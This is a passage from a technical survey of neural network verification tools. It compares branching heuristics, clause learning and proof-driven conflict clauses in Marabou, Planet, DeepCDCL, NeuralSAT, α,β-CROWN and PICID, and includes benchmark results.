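The results behind these totals varied widely between networks. On MNIST networks with layers of 256 ReLUs, pseudo-impact solved 35 more queries than BaBSR with two layers, 17 more with four and eight fewer with six. This agrees with the 2022 pattern, in which the advantage was greatest on small networks. But on an even smaller MNIST network, with 20 layers of 20 ReLUs, pseudo-impact solved only 130 queries to BaBSR's 183. It also did far worse than polarity in Swisa and Katz's tests on the small, six-layer ACAS Xu networks.

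Size alone therefore doesn't explain the results. Pseudo-impact seems to do best on wide, shallow networks and worst on narrow ones with many layers. It doesn't account for a ReLU's layer, which matters more in a deep network. This might explain the difference, but nobody has tested it directly.

When Davis and colleagues also used lookahead for the first few splits of the pseudo-impact search, the number of queries solved rose from 1,174 to 1,201. Most of the gain came from the 20-layer MNIST network and from a set of networks used in computer systems, where the number solved rose from 82 to 94 of 120. Spending more time on the first few splits can therefore help pseudo-impact too.

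### What Marabou 2.0 runs by default

Wu and colleagues (2024) describe a default search that combines these parts. At each new search state, Marabou 2.0 tightens the bounds with DeepPoly, which tracks each neuron's bounds as linear functions of earlier neurons. It then runs DeepSoI, and if this gives no answer, it splits on the ReLU with the highest pseudo-impact. Marabou's own simplex engine solves the LPs unless the user connects an external solver such as Gurobi. Users with Gurobi can also skip the tree search and have Gurobi solve the whole query as a mixed-integer program. Wu and colleagues added this option because the two approaches do well on different queries.

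Other branching rules are still available. *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026) shows how to use a command-line option to select polarity, BaBSR or a rule based on ReLU violations.

The default search uses one thread. The user can run more threads in split-and-conquer mode or portfolio mode. Split-and-conquer mode by default splits input ranges only for networks with at most ten inputs. In portfolio mode, every worker tries the whole query with its own random seed. Different seeds lead to different flips, which produce different pseudo-impact scores and so different splits. The query is solved as soon as one worker finishes.

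A portfolio can do very well on a SAT query, where only one worker needs to find a solution. On an UNSAT query it can only be as fast as the worker with the smallest tree, since no worker can use the branches that another has closed. The README in Guy Katz's copy of the *Marabou* repository recommends the portfolio for fewer than about 30 threads and suggests split-and-conquer for more. This makes sense because each extra seed is less likely to beat the best one so far, whereas dividing the query can give every worker new work.

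### Splits as changes to bounds

Adding an equation to a simplex solver during a search takes a lot of computation because the solver must rebuild its tableau, or table of equations. Marabou 2.0 avoids this by preparing for every possible split before the search begins.

For a ReLU with input z and output a, Marabou adds a variable s with the equation s = a − z and the bound s ≥ 0. The active branch of a split lowers the upper bound of s to zero, which forces a = z, and the inactive branch lowers the upper bound of a to zero. Splitting therefore changes only bounds and leaves the equations as they are. In the two-ReLU query, s for the first ReLU and a₁ both initially lie between 0 and 1, and each branch reduces one of these ranges to the single value 0.

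The variables s and a are also the two terms in DeepSoI's error. The local search tries to reduce one of these terms, while a split forces it to zero.

Wu and colleagues found that this change cut the simplex engine's running time by more than 50%. It also saves memory, because the solver no longer has to store a copy of the tableau at every split to restore later.

### The comparison with an early version

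To measure the overall improvement, Wu and colleagues ran Marabou 2.0 and an early version on 745 queries. The queries came from four applications:

- finding infinite loops in a robot's navigation
- checking a traffic-sign classifier's robustness to haze
- checking activation patterns in ACAS Xu networks
- explaining the decisions of an MNIST classifier

Each run had one core, 8 GB of memory and an hour of processor time, and Marabou 2.0 used no external solver.

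Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as the early version on 428 queries (57%) and at least ten times as fast on 263 (35%). Its median peak memory was 57 MB, compared with 604 MB for the early version. On one SAT query about robot navigation, the time fell from 1,763 seconds to half a second. On several UNSAT queries from the same set, the early version timed out, while Marabou 2.0 finished in 6 to 14 minutes.

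Some queries became slower. One SAT query went from 0.4 to 35.8 seconds, and another from 0.1 to 10.5 seconds. The early version may have found these counterexamples by luck.

These results cannot show how much the new search strategy contributed, because many other parts of the solver also changed. The faster simplex engine alone could make a query twice as fast if simplex took up nearly all of its running time. Marabou 2.0 also tightens bounds differently, and one preprocessing step is about 60 times as fast as before. Much of the memory saving probably comes from no longer copying the tableau. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperforms Reluplex in practice, so the new search probably helped. To measure how much, they would have had to run the old search inside the new solver.

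The 2023 verification competition provides a better comparison between Marabou and other tools. Marabou solved 594 queries, placing second overall and first among the tools that run only on CPUs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which uses GPUs, solved 721.

### Preparing for clause learning

In 2024, Wu and colleagues were still integrating conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) into Marabou. They describe a change in how the solver stores its search data as an important step towards that integration.

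When the solver backtracks, it must restore the bounds and phases that held before the splits it undoes. Marabou 2.0 stores them in context-dependent data structures, an idea from the SMT solver CVC4. Each split raises a counter called the context level, and each structure stores its values from earlier levels. Backtracking lowers the counter to an earlier level and automatically restores the values from that level.

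Suppose a ReLU's input lies between −3 and 5 after four splits. Four more splits narrow the range to between 1 and 2, which fixes the ReLU as active. If the solver then returns to level 4, the bounds go back to −3 and 5, and the ReLU is unfixed again. The solver needs no separate instructions to undo each of the last four splits.

Backjumping requires all the stored information to match the level the solver returns to. If a bound from level 7 remained in place at level 4, the solver might derive a false contradiction. In a plain tree search, this could wrongly close one branch, but with clause learning, the solver could turn the contradiction into a clause and use it to rule out real counterexamples throughout the tree. Learned clauses must survive backtracking, so the solver has to store them separately from the data it restores.

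PICID, a later solver built on Marabou, uses proofs of infeasibility to determine which splits caused a contradiction. A solver can't determine this just by restoring its search state.

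## Clause learning in Planet, DeepCDCL and NeuralSAT

A conflict clause that lists every split on the failed path is always valid and needs no analysis, but it doesn't help an ordinary tree search. Learning helps only when the clause lists fewer splits than the path, and Planet, DeepCDCL and NeuralSAT try to find such clauses in different ways.

### Why the whole path makes a useless clause

Suppose a depth-first search has made eight splits when the relaxation becomes infeasible. The full-path clause requires at least one of the eight ReLUs to be in the opposite phase. Every state the solver visits afterwards takes the opposite phase at one or more of those splits and so satisfies the clause. The clause therefore never prunes a state that the search would otherwise explore. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) make the same point about constraints derived from closed branches in *Scalable Neural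 Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, and add that such a constraint could help in a fresh tree, where the splits come in a different order.

A clause over c of a network's n ReLUs leaves the other n − c free, so it excludes 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ activation patterns. In a network with 20 ReLUs, the eight-split clause excludes 2¹² = 4,096 patterns, exactly those in the branch that just failed.

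Now suppose only two of the eight splits caused the failure. As in the Reluplex example, the query requires y = a + b to be at least 1, where a and b are the outputs of two ReLUs, but this time splits 2 and 8 made both ReLUs inactive. The clause "at least one of these two ReLUs is active" excludes 2¹⁸ = 262,144 patterns, a quarter of the total and 64 times as many as in the failed branch.

If the solver split on the same eight ReLUs in the same order in every branch, the contradiction could appear in 64 branches, one for each combination of the other six phases. After the first, the short clause rules out the remaining 63. When the search makes either ReLU inactive, the clause forces the other to be active. Reluplex's backjumping would not help here, because the latest split is part of the contradiction.

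The ideal clause comes from a minimal infeasible subset, a set of constraints that cannot all hold but would have a solution if any one of them were removed. In the example, the constraints from splits 2 and 8 form such a subset when the network and the query are held fixed. Learning the clause speeds up the solver only if finding this subset, or one nearly as small, takes less time than the clause saves.

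### Planet: a SAT solver runs the search

Planet, Ehlers's verifier, leaves the search to an existing SAT solver called Minisat. Minisat chooses the splits, propagates clauses, backtracks and learns as it would for any Boolean formula. Before each new split, an LP solver checks the relaxation under the phases chosen so far. If the relaxation is infeasible, Planet looks for a short clause by a method called elastic filtering:

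1. Give every split on the path a slack variable, the amount by which a solution may violate that split's constraint.
2. Minimise a weighted sum of the slacks.
3. Fix the largest slack at zero, so that its constraint must hold exactly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the LP has no solution. The splits whose slacks are now fixed form the clause.

In the example, the slacks loosen a = 0 to a ≤ s₂ and b = 0 to b ≤ s₈. The query requires a + b ≥ 1, so the two slacks must sum to at least 1. The LP solver may return s₂ = 1 with all other slacks at zero. After Planet fixes s₂ at zero, the next solution has s₈ = 1. Once Planet also fixes s₈ at zero, the LP has no solution, and three LP calls have reduced eight splits to two.

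Elastic filtering doesn't always find a minimal subset. Suppose splits 2, 3 and 8 contradict the query, as do splits 5, 6 and 8, and the two contradictions are equally large. The method may fix the slacks of splits 8, 2, 5 and 3 in that order, so the clause contains all four splits although split 5 is unnecessary.

Planet can also learn clauses when the relaxation has a solution. It uses the LP solver to minimize the sum of the unfixed ReLUs' outputs. If the minimum is above zero, at least one of those ReLUs must be active while the current splits hold, and Planet stores this as a clause. For the two-ReLU query from the opening section, which requires a₁ + a₂ ≥ 0.8, Planet would learn that at least one ReLU is active before making any split. It also records which ReLUs the LP solution satisfies exactly. If Minisat later assigns them the same phases, Planet can skip the LP call.

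Ehlers tested Planet on 500 queries about a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Gurobi and the SMT solver Yices were too slow to be practical. When Ehlers added the inequalities of Planet's relaxation to their input, Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet in most cases, but Yices remained slower. Since Yices learns clauses with or without the added inequalities, the relaxation must account for much of the improvement.

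Ehlers did not run Planet with learning switched off. He reports that elastic filtering made the clauses much shorter, but gives no lengths.

His second case study used a classifier for handwritten digits. In 1 minute 47 seconds, Planet proved that changing the inner pixels by up to 8% of the colour range could not turn a particular 3 into a 4. With a limit of 12%, it timed out after four hours. Its output showed that it was learning long clauses, which Ehlers takes as a sign that the query was hard. Long clauses exclude few patterns, so learning could do little to help with this harder query.

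### DeepCDCL: learning in separate threads

Elastic filtering needs one LP call for each split in the clause and a final call to confirm the contradiction. In Planet, the search waits for all of them. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *DEEPCDCL* that the analysis often took significant time, so they moved it into separate threads. Their verifier, DeepCDCL, uses the SMT solver Z3 to handle the clauses, Marabou to examine search states and Gurobi to solve the LPs.

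When a solver thread closes a branch, it adds the full-path clause, puts the path in a shared pool and continues searching. An analyser thread takes the path, looks for a shorter clause and puts the result in a second pool. At the start of each round, every solver thread collects the new clauses from the second pool, so it can use clauses learned from other threads' branches. The analysers always work on the latest path, so they don't spend time on parts of the search that the solvers have already left.

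The analysis can also fail. It starts from the query's initial constraints, probably without the tighter bounds that Marabou derived along the path, so the LP may still have a solution even with all the splits imposed. Ordinary elastic filtering would detect this only after fixing the slacks one by one. DeepCDCL imposes all the splits first and stops the analysis if a solution remains.

If there is no solution, DeepCDCL uses a binary search to find a smaller set of splits. Liu and colleagues describe this step only briefly. A natural version would rank the splits by slack and search for the shortest prefix of the list that is still infeasible. For a path of 30 splits, this would take about five additional LP calls, while elastic filtering needs 13 calls to find a clause with 12 splits.

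Liu and colleagues compared DeepCDCL with Marabou, giving each 20 threads. DeepCDCL used ten to search and ten to analyse conflicts. On the ACAS Xu networks, with four properties and a limit of 30 minutes per query, DeepCDCL solved 47 more UNSAT queries and two more SAT queries than Marabou. (The benchmark is inferred, because Liu and colleagues do not name it for these figures but give separate ones for MNIST.) DeepCDCL was more than 100 times as fast as Marabou on 11 queries.

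The MNIST test used 470 robustness queries, after Liu and colleagues removed 97 that an adversarial attack could solve. DeepCDCL was faster than Marabou on almost all the UNSAT queries and solved four more within the one-hour limit, but it solved six fewer SAT queries. Liu and colleagues explain that once DeepCDCL enters a part of the search tree without a counterexample, it stays there until it has proved that none exists, while Marabou's threads spread more widely. DeepCDCL also had only half as many threads searching.

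Short learned clauses can make the search much smaller. On one UNSAT query for a network with two layers of 256 ReLUs, Marabou needed 179 search states and DeepCDCL needed 17. Each conflict DeepCDCL found involved at most two ReLUs. It first learned that ReLU A could not be active. It then learned that ReLU B could not be active while A was inactive, so B had to be inactive too. With B inactive, the constraints forced ReLU C to be inactive. DeepCDCL then learned that A and C could not both be inactive, which contradicted the earlier deductions and ended the search.

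Liu and colleagues chose this query as an illustration, and they did not run DeepCDCL without clause learning. They also made DeepCDCL split the input region a limited number of times before splitting on ReLUs, and gave it simpler data structures for backtracking than Marabou's. Input splitting is particularly effective on ACAS Xu, where DeepCDCL solved 47 more UNSAT queries, compared with four more on MNIST. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from clause learning.

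### NeuralSAT: implication graphs and restarts

*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) combines clause learning with much stronger bound propagation. Its verifier, NeuralSAT, has one Boolean variable per ReLU, like the SAT solver in the opening section. The initial clauses only require each ReLU to be active or inactive, which rules out no assignments. All further information about the network comes from the theory solver.

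At each search state, the theory solver first runs an LP with the phases chosen so far. If the LP has a solution, NeuralSAT tightens the input ranges and calculates bounds for every neuron with LiRPA, a library that α,β-CROWN also uses. If the output bounds rule out a counterexample, the branch has failed. Otherwise, NeuralSAT fixes every ReLU whose bounds allow only one phase. Deriving all such consequences added only about 4% to NeuralSAT's running time on average, although SMT researchers generally consider it inefficient.

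NeuralSAT records why each clause forced a phase in an implication graph. Duong and colleagues give an example with five ReLUs and four clauses:

- If ReLU 1 is active, so is ReLU 2.
- If ReLU 1 is active and ReLU 5 is inactive, ReLU 3 is active.
- If ReLU 2 is active, so is ReLU 4.
- ReLUs 3 and 4 are not both active.

Suppose the search makes ReLU 5 inactive at split 3 and ReLU 1 active at split 6. The clauses force ReLUs 2, 4 and 3 to be active, which violates the last clause. NeuralSAT traces the conflict backwards. ReLU 3 was active because of ReLUs 1 and 5, and ReLU 4 was active because of ReLU 2, which depended on ReLU 1. The learned clause is therefore "ReLU 1 is inactive or ReLU 5 is active". NeuralSAT jumps back to split 3, where ReLU 5 is still inactive, so the new clause forces ReLU 1 to be inactive.

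This analysis can shorten a clause when earlier clauses have forced some of the phases. But if the theory solver finds that eight splits are jointly infeasible, the graph doesn't show which of them were needed for the conflict. The algorithm in the 2023 paper has no step like elastic filtering, so the clause apparently has to include all eight. Combining it with the clause from the opposite phase of the eighth split gives only a clause for the first seven.

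Restarts can make these long clauses useful. NeuralSAT abandons its search tree after a set number of search states or a set time, such as 300 states or 50 seconds. It keeps the learned clauses and starts again with a different order of splits. Suppose a clause excludes the combination of phases chosen at splits 1, 2 and 3 of the old tree. If the new search begins with the phases from splits 3 and 2, the clause forces the remaining ReLU into its other phase, and the search skips a branch.

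### What the ablation tests

Duong and colleagues tested restarts on 60 difficult robustness queries on 42 networks for small colour photographs. NeuralSAT solved 58 of them with up to three restarts and 38 without. The median number of splits also fell by 9%.

This is their only ablation of the search, and NeuralSAT learned clauses in both versions, so the 20 additional queries could have come from the learned clauses, the new split orders or both. Duong and colleagues argue that restarting without the clauses would be like rerunning a verifier with another random seed and would help little, but they did not test this. Comparing restarts that keep the clauses with restarts that discard them would have measured what the clauses contribute.

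They nevertheless credit clause learning for NeuralSAT's ability to handle much larger networks than Marabou. The table shows the number of properties proved and counterexamples found in their main experiments.

| Verifier | ACAS Xu (186) | MNIST (90) | CIFAR2020 (203) | ResNet (144) | Hard set (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 + 46 | 56 + 22 | 148 + 42 | 49 + 23 | 60 + 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 137 + 47 | 34 + 23 | 144 + 43 | 38 + 23 | 58 + 0 |
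| MN-BaB | 105 + 47 | 36 + 10 | 145 + 36 | 34 + 23 | 47 + 0 |
| nnenum | 139 + 47 | 39 + 13 | 50 + 18 | – | – |
| Marabou, 2021 | 138 + 46 | 35 + 20 | – | – | – |
| Marabou, 2022 | 97 + 45 | 29 + 18 | – | – | – |

(A dash means that the verifier did not work on the benchmark. NeuralSAT is the only one in the table that learns clauses.)

Marabou has no results on the three benchmarks with larger networks, and it reported errors on all the CIFAR2020 queries. Duong and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a direct comparison impossible. NeuralSAT also used LiRPA's bounds and a GPU for the large networks, so faster and tighter bounds could have contributed as much to its results there as learned clauses did.

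α,β-CROWN is a better comparison because it relies on the same library for its bounds. It solved more queries than NeuralSAT on every benchmark, without learning clauses. This doesn't prove that learning was useless, since α,β-CROWN had four years of development behind it and its developers had tuned about ten parameters for each benchmark. But it does show that a verifier can reach this scale without learning. MN-BaB's result on the hard set points the same way. It solved 47 queries, nine more than NeuralSAT did when it learned clauses but never restarted.

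Duong and colleagues also cite the number of patterns that their clauses exclude. In the largest network, which has 62,464 ReLUs, the average clause involved 16 of them and so excluded 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ patterns, or one in every 65,536. A plain search excludes just as many whenever it closes a branch 16 splits deep. The count would be evidence for learning if the failed paths were much longer than 16 splits, but the paper does not give their lengths.

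### When learning costs more than it saves

NeuralSAT scored slightly lower than the 2021 version of Marabou on the two benchmarks with small networks. The scoring gave ten points for a proof and one for a counterexample. On ACAS Xu, each solved 184 queries, but NeuralSAT proved one property fewer and found one more counterexample. On MNIST, NeuralSAT solved two more queries in total but again proved one property fewer.

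Duong and colleagues attribute Marabou's strength on ACAS Xu to optimisations for small networks, such as input splitting. They suggest that clause learning can remove much of the search only on large, long-running queries. This is consistent with the fact that a learned clause can only save work the solver has yet to do. But the results don't show that learning slowed NeuralSAT down on ACAS Xu, because the experiments didn't include a run without learning.

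The clearest evidence of overhead comes from easy queries and SAT queries. Restarts made NeuralSAT slower on the ten queries it solved fastest, because it had to repeat part of its search. When a query needs only a few splits, a learned clause has almost no chance to prune the search, and elastic filtering would add several LP calls to each failure. A SAT query may end before the search reaches any branch that a clause would have closed. DeepCDCL's losses on MNIST are consistent with this, although half of its threads were doing conflict analysis.

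Later versions of NeuralSAT closed the gap on small networks. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer report in their 2025 tool paper, *NeuralSAT*, that the verifier now solves all 186 ACAS Xu queries, as α,β-CROWN does. Across the benchmarks of the 2024 verification competition, NeuralSAT proved 1,296 properties and α,β-CROWN 1,298.

Most of the reported improvements have little to do with learning. NeuralSAT now explores both phases of a split in parallel and exchanges clauses between the branches. It also solves small integer programs to prove that some ReLUs can have only one phase, so the search never has to split on them. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) attributes a large improvement to the integer programs, the parallel search and restarts.

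In the newest changes described in the tool paper, NeuralSAT handles several output conditions at once on networks with many outputs, using looser bounds that need less memory. This raised the share of queries solved from 64.5% to 76.5% on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. For networks with small fully connected layers, NeuralSAT now first tries to solve the whole query as an integer program and skips the clause-learning search if that succeeds.

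NeuralSAT came second in VNN-COMP 2024, behind α,β-CROWN. It came fourth in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). α,β-CROWN won again that year, and Marabou did not take part.

### Cutting planes instead of clauses

α,β-CROWN now also learns from closed branches, through a technique called BICCOS, which Zhou and colleagues developed. A Boolean clause forces a phase only after the search has chosen all the others in the clause, whereas BICCOS adds a linear inequality, or cutting plane, to the relaxation itself. Each unfixed ReLU has a variable z, which is 0 for inactive and 1 for active but can take any value in between in the relaxation. If two ReLUs cannot both be inactive, the inequality is z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1. This excludes a relaxed solution with z₁ = z₂ = 0.3 even if the search has split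 on neither ReLU. BICCOS also needs short conflicts, so it drops the splits that contributed least to the bound and checks whether the others still close the branch. Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with and without these inequalities, using the same branching rule, which is the kind of test that Planet, DeepCDCL and NeuralSAT lack. The number of properties proved rose from 119 to 125 of 200 on CIFAR-100 and from 135 to 140 of 200 on Tiny ImageNet, another set of photographs. The search for shorter conflicts added about 3 to 20 seconds on hard queries, so Zhou and colleagues warn that the inequalities may not pay off under a short time limit.

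## PICID: conflict clauses derived from proofs in Marabou

PICID learns a conflict clause from the proof that a branch has failed. When Marabou's simplex engine finds that the constraints at a search state contradict each other, it can also produce a short arithmetic proof of the contradiction. This proof uses only some of the bounds at that state, and PICID traces those bounds back to the splits that caused them. PICID starts from this existing proof, whereas Planet and DeepCDCL shorten their clauses by solving more LPs after a branch fails.

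Isac and colleagues first posted the method in March 2025 and have since revised the paper to describe a complete tool. PICID stands for "Proof-driven Identification of Clauses In DNN verification" (DNN means deep neural network). The SAT solver CaDiCaL directs the search, and an extended version of Marabou is the theory solver. For UNSAT queries, PICID also writes a proof of the whole result that an independent program can check. It currently supports only ReLU networks.

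### A contradiction as a weighted sum

Marabou stores the linear part of a query as equations whose right-hand side is zero, together with a lower and an upper bound for each variable. Any solution makes every left-hand side zero, so every weighted sum of the left-hand sides is also zero. If the bounds keep some weighted sum below zero, no solution exists. The list of weights in that sum is called a proof vector.

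To test a proof vector, the solver adds up the weighted equations and collects the terms into a single expression:

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ.

This expression is largest when each variable with a positive coefficient is at its upper bound and each variable with a negative coefficient is at its lower bound. If this maximum is negative, the constraints are infeasible. Conversely, the Farkas lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees that whenever the constraints are infeasible, some proof vector makes this maximum negative.

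Simplex produces the weights as a by-product. Each row of its tableau is a weighted sum of the original equations, and simplex detects infeasibility when the bounds make one of these rows impossible to satisfy. The weights used to form that row are the proof vector.

Isac and colleagues illustrate the method with a proof vector whose weights are 1, −1, −1, −1 and 1. The resulting sum is

i₁ − 3i₂ − i₃ + s₁ − s₂ + o,

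and its largest possible value is −1. Here i₁, i₂ and i₃ are the network's inputs and o is its output. As in Marabou 2.0, s is the difference between a ReLU's output and its input, s = a − z. (The paper writes a₁ and a₂ for s₁ and s₂.)

The following five equations, for a network with two ReLUs, give exactly this sum. The paper's own network may have different weights and bounds.

| Equation | Weight |
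|---|---|
| 3i₁ − 2i₂ − z₁ = 0 | 1 |
| 2i₁ + i₂ + i₃ − z₂ = 0 | −1 |
| a₂ − a₁ − o = 0 | −1 |
| a₁ − z₁ − s₁ = 0 | −1 |
| a₂ − z₂ − s₂ = 0 | 1 |

When the solver adds them up with these weights, z₁, z₂, a₁ and a₂ all cancel. Suppose the query restricts i₁ to between −1 and 1, i₂ to between 1 and 2, i₃ to between 0 and 1, and the output o to at most 1. The input of ReLU 1 then ranges from −7 to 1 and the input of ReLU 2 from −1 to 5, so both ReLUs are unfixed.

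The search makes ReLU 2 active, then ReLU 1, and simplex finds a contradiction. The table shows the bound the proof uses for each term.

| Term | Bound | Largest value | Where the bound comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| i₁ | i₁ ≤ 1 | 1 | the query |
| −3i₂ | i₂ ≥ 1 | −3 | the query |
| −i₃ | i₃ ≥ 0 | 0 | the query |
| s₁ | s₁ ≤ 0 | 0 | the split that made ReLU 1 active |
| −s₂ | s₂ ≥ 0 | 0 | true of every ReLU |
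| o | o ≤ 1 | 1 | the query |

The largest values add up to −1, which proves the contradiction. Only one of the six bounds comes from a split. Before that split, s₁ could be as large as 7, so the same sum could reach 6.

The conflict clause is therefore "ReLU 1 is inactive". The split on ReLU 2 lowered the upper bound of s₂ to zero, but the proof uses only the lower bound, which held from the start. A clause listing the whole path would have required only one or both of the two ReLUs to be inactive. The shorter clause fixes ReLU 1 as inactive for the rest of the search, without excluding the real counterexamples, such as i₁ = −1, i₂ = 1, i₃ = 0, where both ReLUs are inactive and the output is 0.

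### Tracing bounds that the solver derived

In a larger network, the solver derives many of the bounds in a proof during the search, often by reasoning about a ReLU, rather than taking them from the query or a split. For example, if the input z of a ReLU is at least 1, the ReLU must be active, so s is at most 0. Marabou records such a step as a lemma with a causing bound (z ≥ 1) and a derived bound (s ≤ 0). It also stores a proof vector for the causing bound, so the derived bound can be traced further back.

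PICID builds the clause as follows:

1. It calculates the weighted sum for the contradiction and lists the bound used for each variable.
2. It ignores bounds that come from the query. For a bound that comes from a split, it adds the opposite phase to the clause. It puts bounds that come from lemmas on a separate list.
3. It removes from this list the lemmas that the contradiction does not need.
4. For each remaining lemma, it takes the proof vector of the causing bound and repeats the procedure, using only bounds that existed when the solver derived the lemma.

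The recursion must end because Marabou numbers its lemmas in the order it derives them, and a lemma's proof can depend only on lemmas with lower numbers, so every bound can be traced back to the query or to a split.

Suppose a query requires y ≥ 1, where y = a + b, and a and b are the outputs of ReLUs A and B. The input of B is c − x, where c is the output of an earlier ReLU C and x is a network input of at least 0.5. Split 2 makes A inactive and split 5 makes C inactive, but the solver finds the contradiction only after split 8.

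The proof uses the equation a + b − y = 0, whose left-hand side is at most 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The lower bound on y comes from the query and the upper bound on a from split 2, so PICID adds "A is active" to the clause. The upper bound on b comes from a lemma that B is inactive, since its input is at most −0.5. PICID traces this lemma back to the equation for B's input and the bounds c ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5. The first bound comes from split 5 and the second from the query.

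The finished clause is "A is active or C is active". Splits 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 don't appear in it, nor does B, although B's output is part of the contradiction.

The third step removes lemmas that contribute too little to matter. Suppose a weighted sum is at most −1, and a lemma lowered the upper bound of a variable with coefficient 1 from 0.6 to 0. With the old bound, the sum would be at most −0.4, which is still negative, so PICID can drop the lemma. Any split that appears only in the lemma's proof then stays out of the clause. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026) developed this procedure in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* to shorten proofs, and PICID uses it to shorten clauses as well.

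### Clauses that are still too long

The resulting clause is always valid, but it may not be the shortest possible, because a contradiction can have several proof vectors and simplex returns only one. Another might involve fewer splits.

The algorithm can also keep a split that even this proof vector doesn't need. It removes lemmas when the sum would stay negative without them, but adds a split to the clause whenever one of the split's bounds appears in the sum. For example, if a split lowered the sum from −0.7 to −1, the clause would include that split even though a sum of −0.7 is already enough for a contradiction.

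The 2025 version of the paper has a separate procedure for this problem. It sorts the splits in a clause by the order the search made them, removes the later half, and checks whether the old proof vector still gives a negative sum. If so, it continues with the earlier half. Otherwise, it uses a recursive binary search to find splits to remove from each half.

Suppose a clause has four splits and the sum would be at most 0.5 without any of them. In the order the search made them, the splits lower this bound by 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, which gives −1.2. The solver first checks the first two splits alone, which give −0.3, so it can drop the last two. It then checks the first alone, which gives −0.1, so it can drop the second as well, leaving a single split. Splits 3 and 4 together would also have been enough, but Isac and colleagues prefer early splits because such clauses can prune the tree nearer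 the root.

Each check needs only a little arithmetic, since the weights are fixed and only the bounds change. But a failed check is inconclusive, because a different proof vector might still show that the shorter clause is valid. Only a new LP call or verification query could determine this. This procedure avoids the extra calls that Planet makes, but does some unnecessary splits as a result.

### How CaDiCaL and Marabou work together

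PICID represents the phase of each ReLU with a Boolean variable in CaDiCaL, while Marabou keeps the equations and bounds. The two programs communicate through IPASIR-UP, a standard interface for connecting a SAT solver to other reasoning procedures, so another SAT solver that supports IPASIR-UP could in principle replace CaDiCaL.

The search goes through these steps:

1. CaDiCaL calls PICID for the next split. PICID returns a ReLU and a phase.
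2. CaDiCaL opens a new level of the search, and PICID saves its current state. Marabou then fixes the chosen phase and tightens the bounds.
3. CaDiCaL calls for any further phases that follow. Marabou returns those that the new bounds have fixed, one at a time.
4. If Marabou finds a contradiction, PICID derives a conflict clause from the proof and passes it to CaDiCaL.
5. CaDiCaL uses the clause to decide how far to back up. Marabou then restores the bounds and phases from that level, with the same kind of context-dependent storage that Marabou 2.0 introduced.
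6. If CaDiCaL has assigned a phase to every ReLU without a conflict, Marabou checks whether an actual solution has these phases. If it does, the query is SAT.

In the example with ReLUs A, B and C, the conflict clause requires A or C to be active. CaDiCaL can return to split 2, where A is inactive, and the clause forces C to be active there. This discards splits 3 to 8. Reluplex's backjumping would have returned only to split 5.

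CaDiCaL sometimes needs a reason clause, which explains why Marabou fixed a phase. After split 5, for example, Marabou reports that B must be inactive. If this phase later contributes to a conflict between clauses, CaDiCaL requests a reason clause, and PICID can use the proof of B's phase to return "if C is inactive, B is inactive". A reason clause that listed all five splits made so far would make learned clauses much longer. PICID produces reason clauses only on request, so it doesn't analyse every phase that Marabou fixes.

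### Splitting where recent conflicts occurred

PICID chooses the next split by combining Marabou's branching heuristics with VSIDS (variable state independent decaying sum), a rule developed for the SAT solver Chaff in 2001. VSIDS raises a variable's score when it appears in a newly learned clause and regularly reduces all scores, so recent conflicts have the most influence.

Suppose each appearance adds 1 and all scores are halved before every new conflict. A ReLU that appeared in the last two clauses has a score of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A ReLU that appeared in three clauses, four to six conflicts before the latest one, has a score of only about 0.11. (SAT solvers usually reduce scores more slowly than this.)

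PICID scores each phase of each ReLU and selects the highest, which determines both the ReLU to split on and the phase to explore first. Marabou's rules complement VSIDS. Polarity and BaBSR, for example, use the network and its bounds, so they can rank the ReLUs before the search has found any conflict. VSIDS has no information at that stage, but later it can identify groups of ReLUs that repeatedly cause contradictions together.

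This focus on recent conflicts should help with UNSAT queries, because the solver tends to finish one difficult part of the tree before moving to another. On a SAT query, it may keep the solver in a part that contains no counterexample. Liu and colleagues gave a similar explanation for DeepCDCL's losses on SAT queries. When Isac and colleagues compared PICID with Marabou, they did not test how much VSIDS contributes, so both effects are conjectures for PICID.

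### Results on four benchmarks

Isac and colleagues compare PICID with a version of Marabou that produces proofs in the same format. They use ACAS Xu and three other benchmarks from the verification competition. CERSYVE comes from research on safe control and has networks with 64 to 198 neurons. SAFENLP contains language-processing networks with 128 neurons. The MNIST_FC networks classify digits and have two or four hidden layers of 256 neurons each.

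A robustness property for MNIST_FC covers nine wrong digits, and PICID cannot yet handle them in one query. Isac and colleagues therefore divided each property into nine queries, one per wrong digit. The 540 queries represent 60 properties, and a property holds only if all nine queries are UNSAT.

The time limit was 90 minutes for ACAS Xu and MNIST_FC and 30 minutes for the other two, with 32 GB of memory. Marabou and the basic version of PICID used one core. A third configuration used 16 cores and Split-and-Conquer, which divides a query among parallel workers. The table gives the results from the tool-paper version. The average times cover only queries that all three configurations solved.

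| Benchmark | Solver | SAT solved | UNSAT solved | Average time, SAT (s) | Average time, UNSAT (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (180) | Marabou | 40 | 84 | 465 | 647 |
| | PICID | 41 | 98 | 200 | 256 |
| | PICID, 16 cores | 45 | 109 | 81 | 147 |
| CERSYVE (20) | Marabou | 10 | 8 | 24.9 | 253 |
| | PICID | 9 | 9 | 5.9 | 90 |
| | PICID, 16 cores | 9 | 10 | 3.9 | 56 |
| SAFENLP (1,080) | Marabou | 576 | 204 | 0.95 | 115 |
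| | PICID | 626 | 249 | 1.18 | 19 |
| | PICID, 16 cores | 635 | 267 | 1.20 | 8.9 |
| MNIST_FC (540) | Marabou | 37 | 166 | 586 | 336 |
| | PICID | 30 | 212 | 1,037 | 58 |
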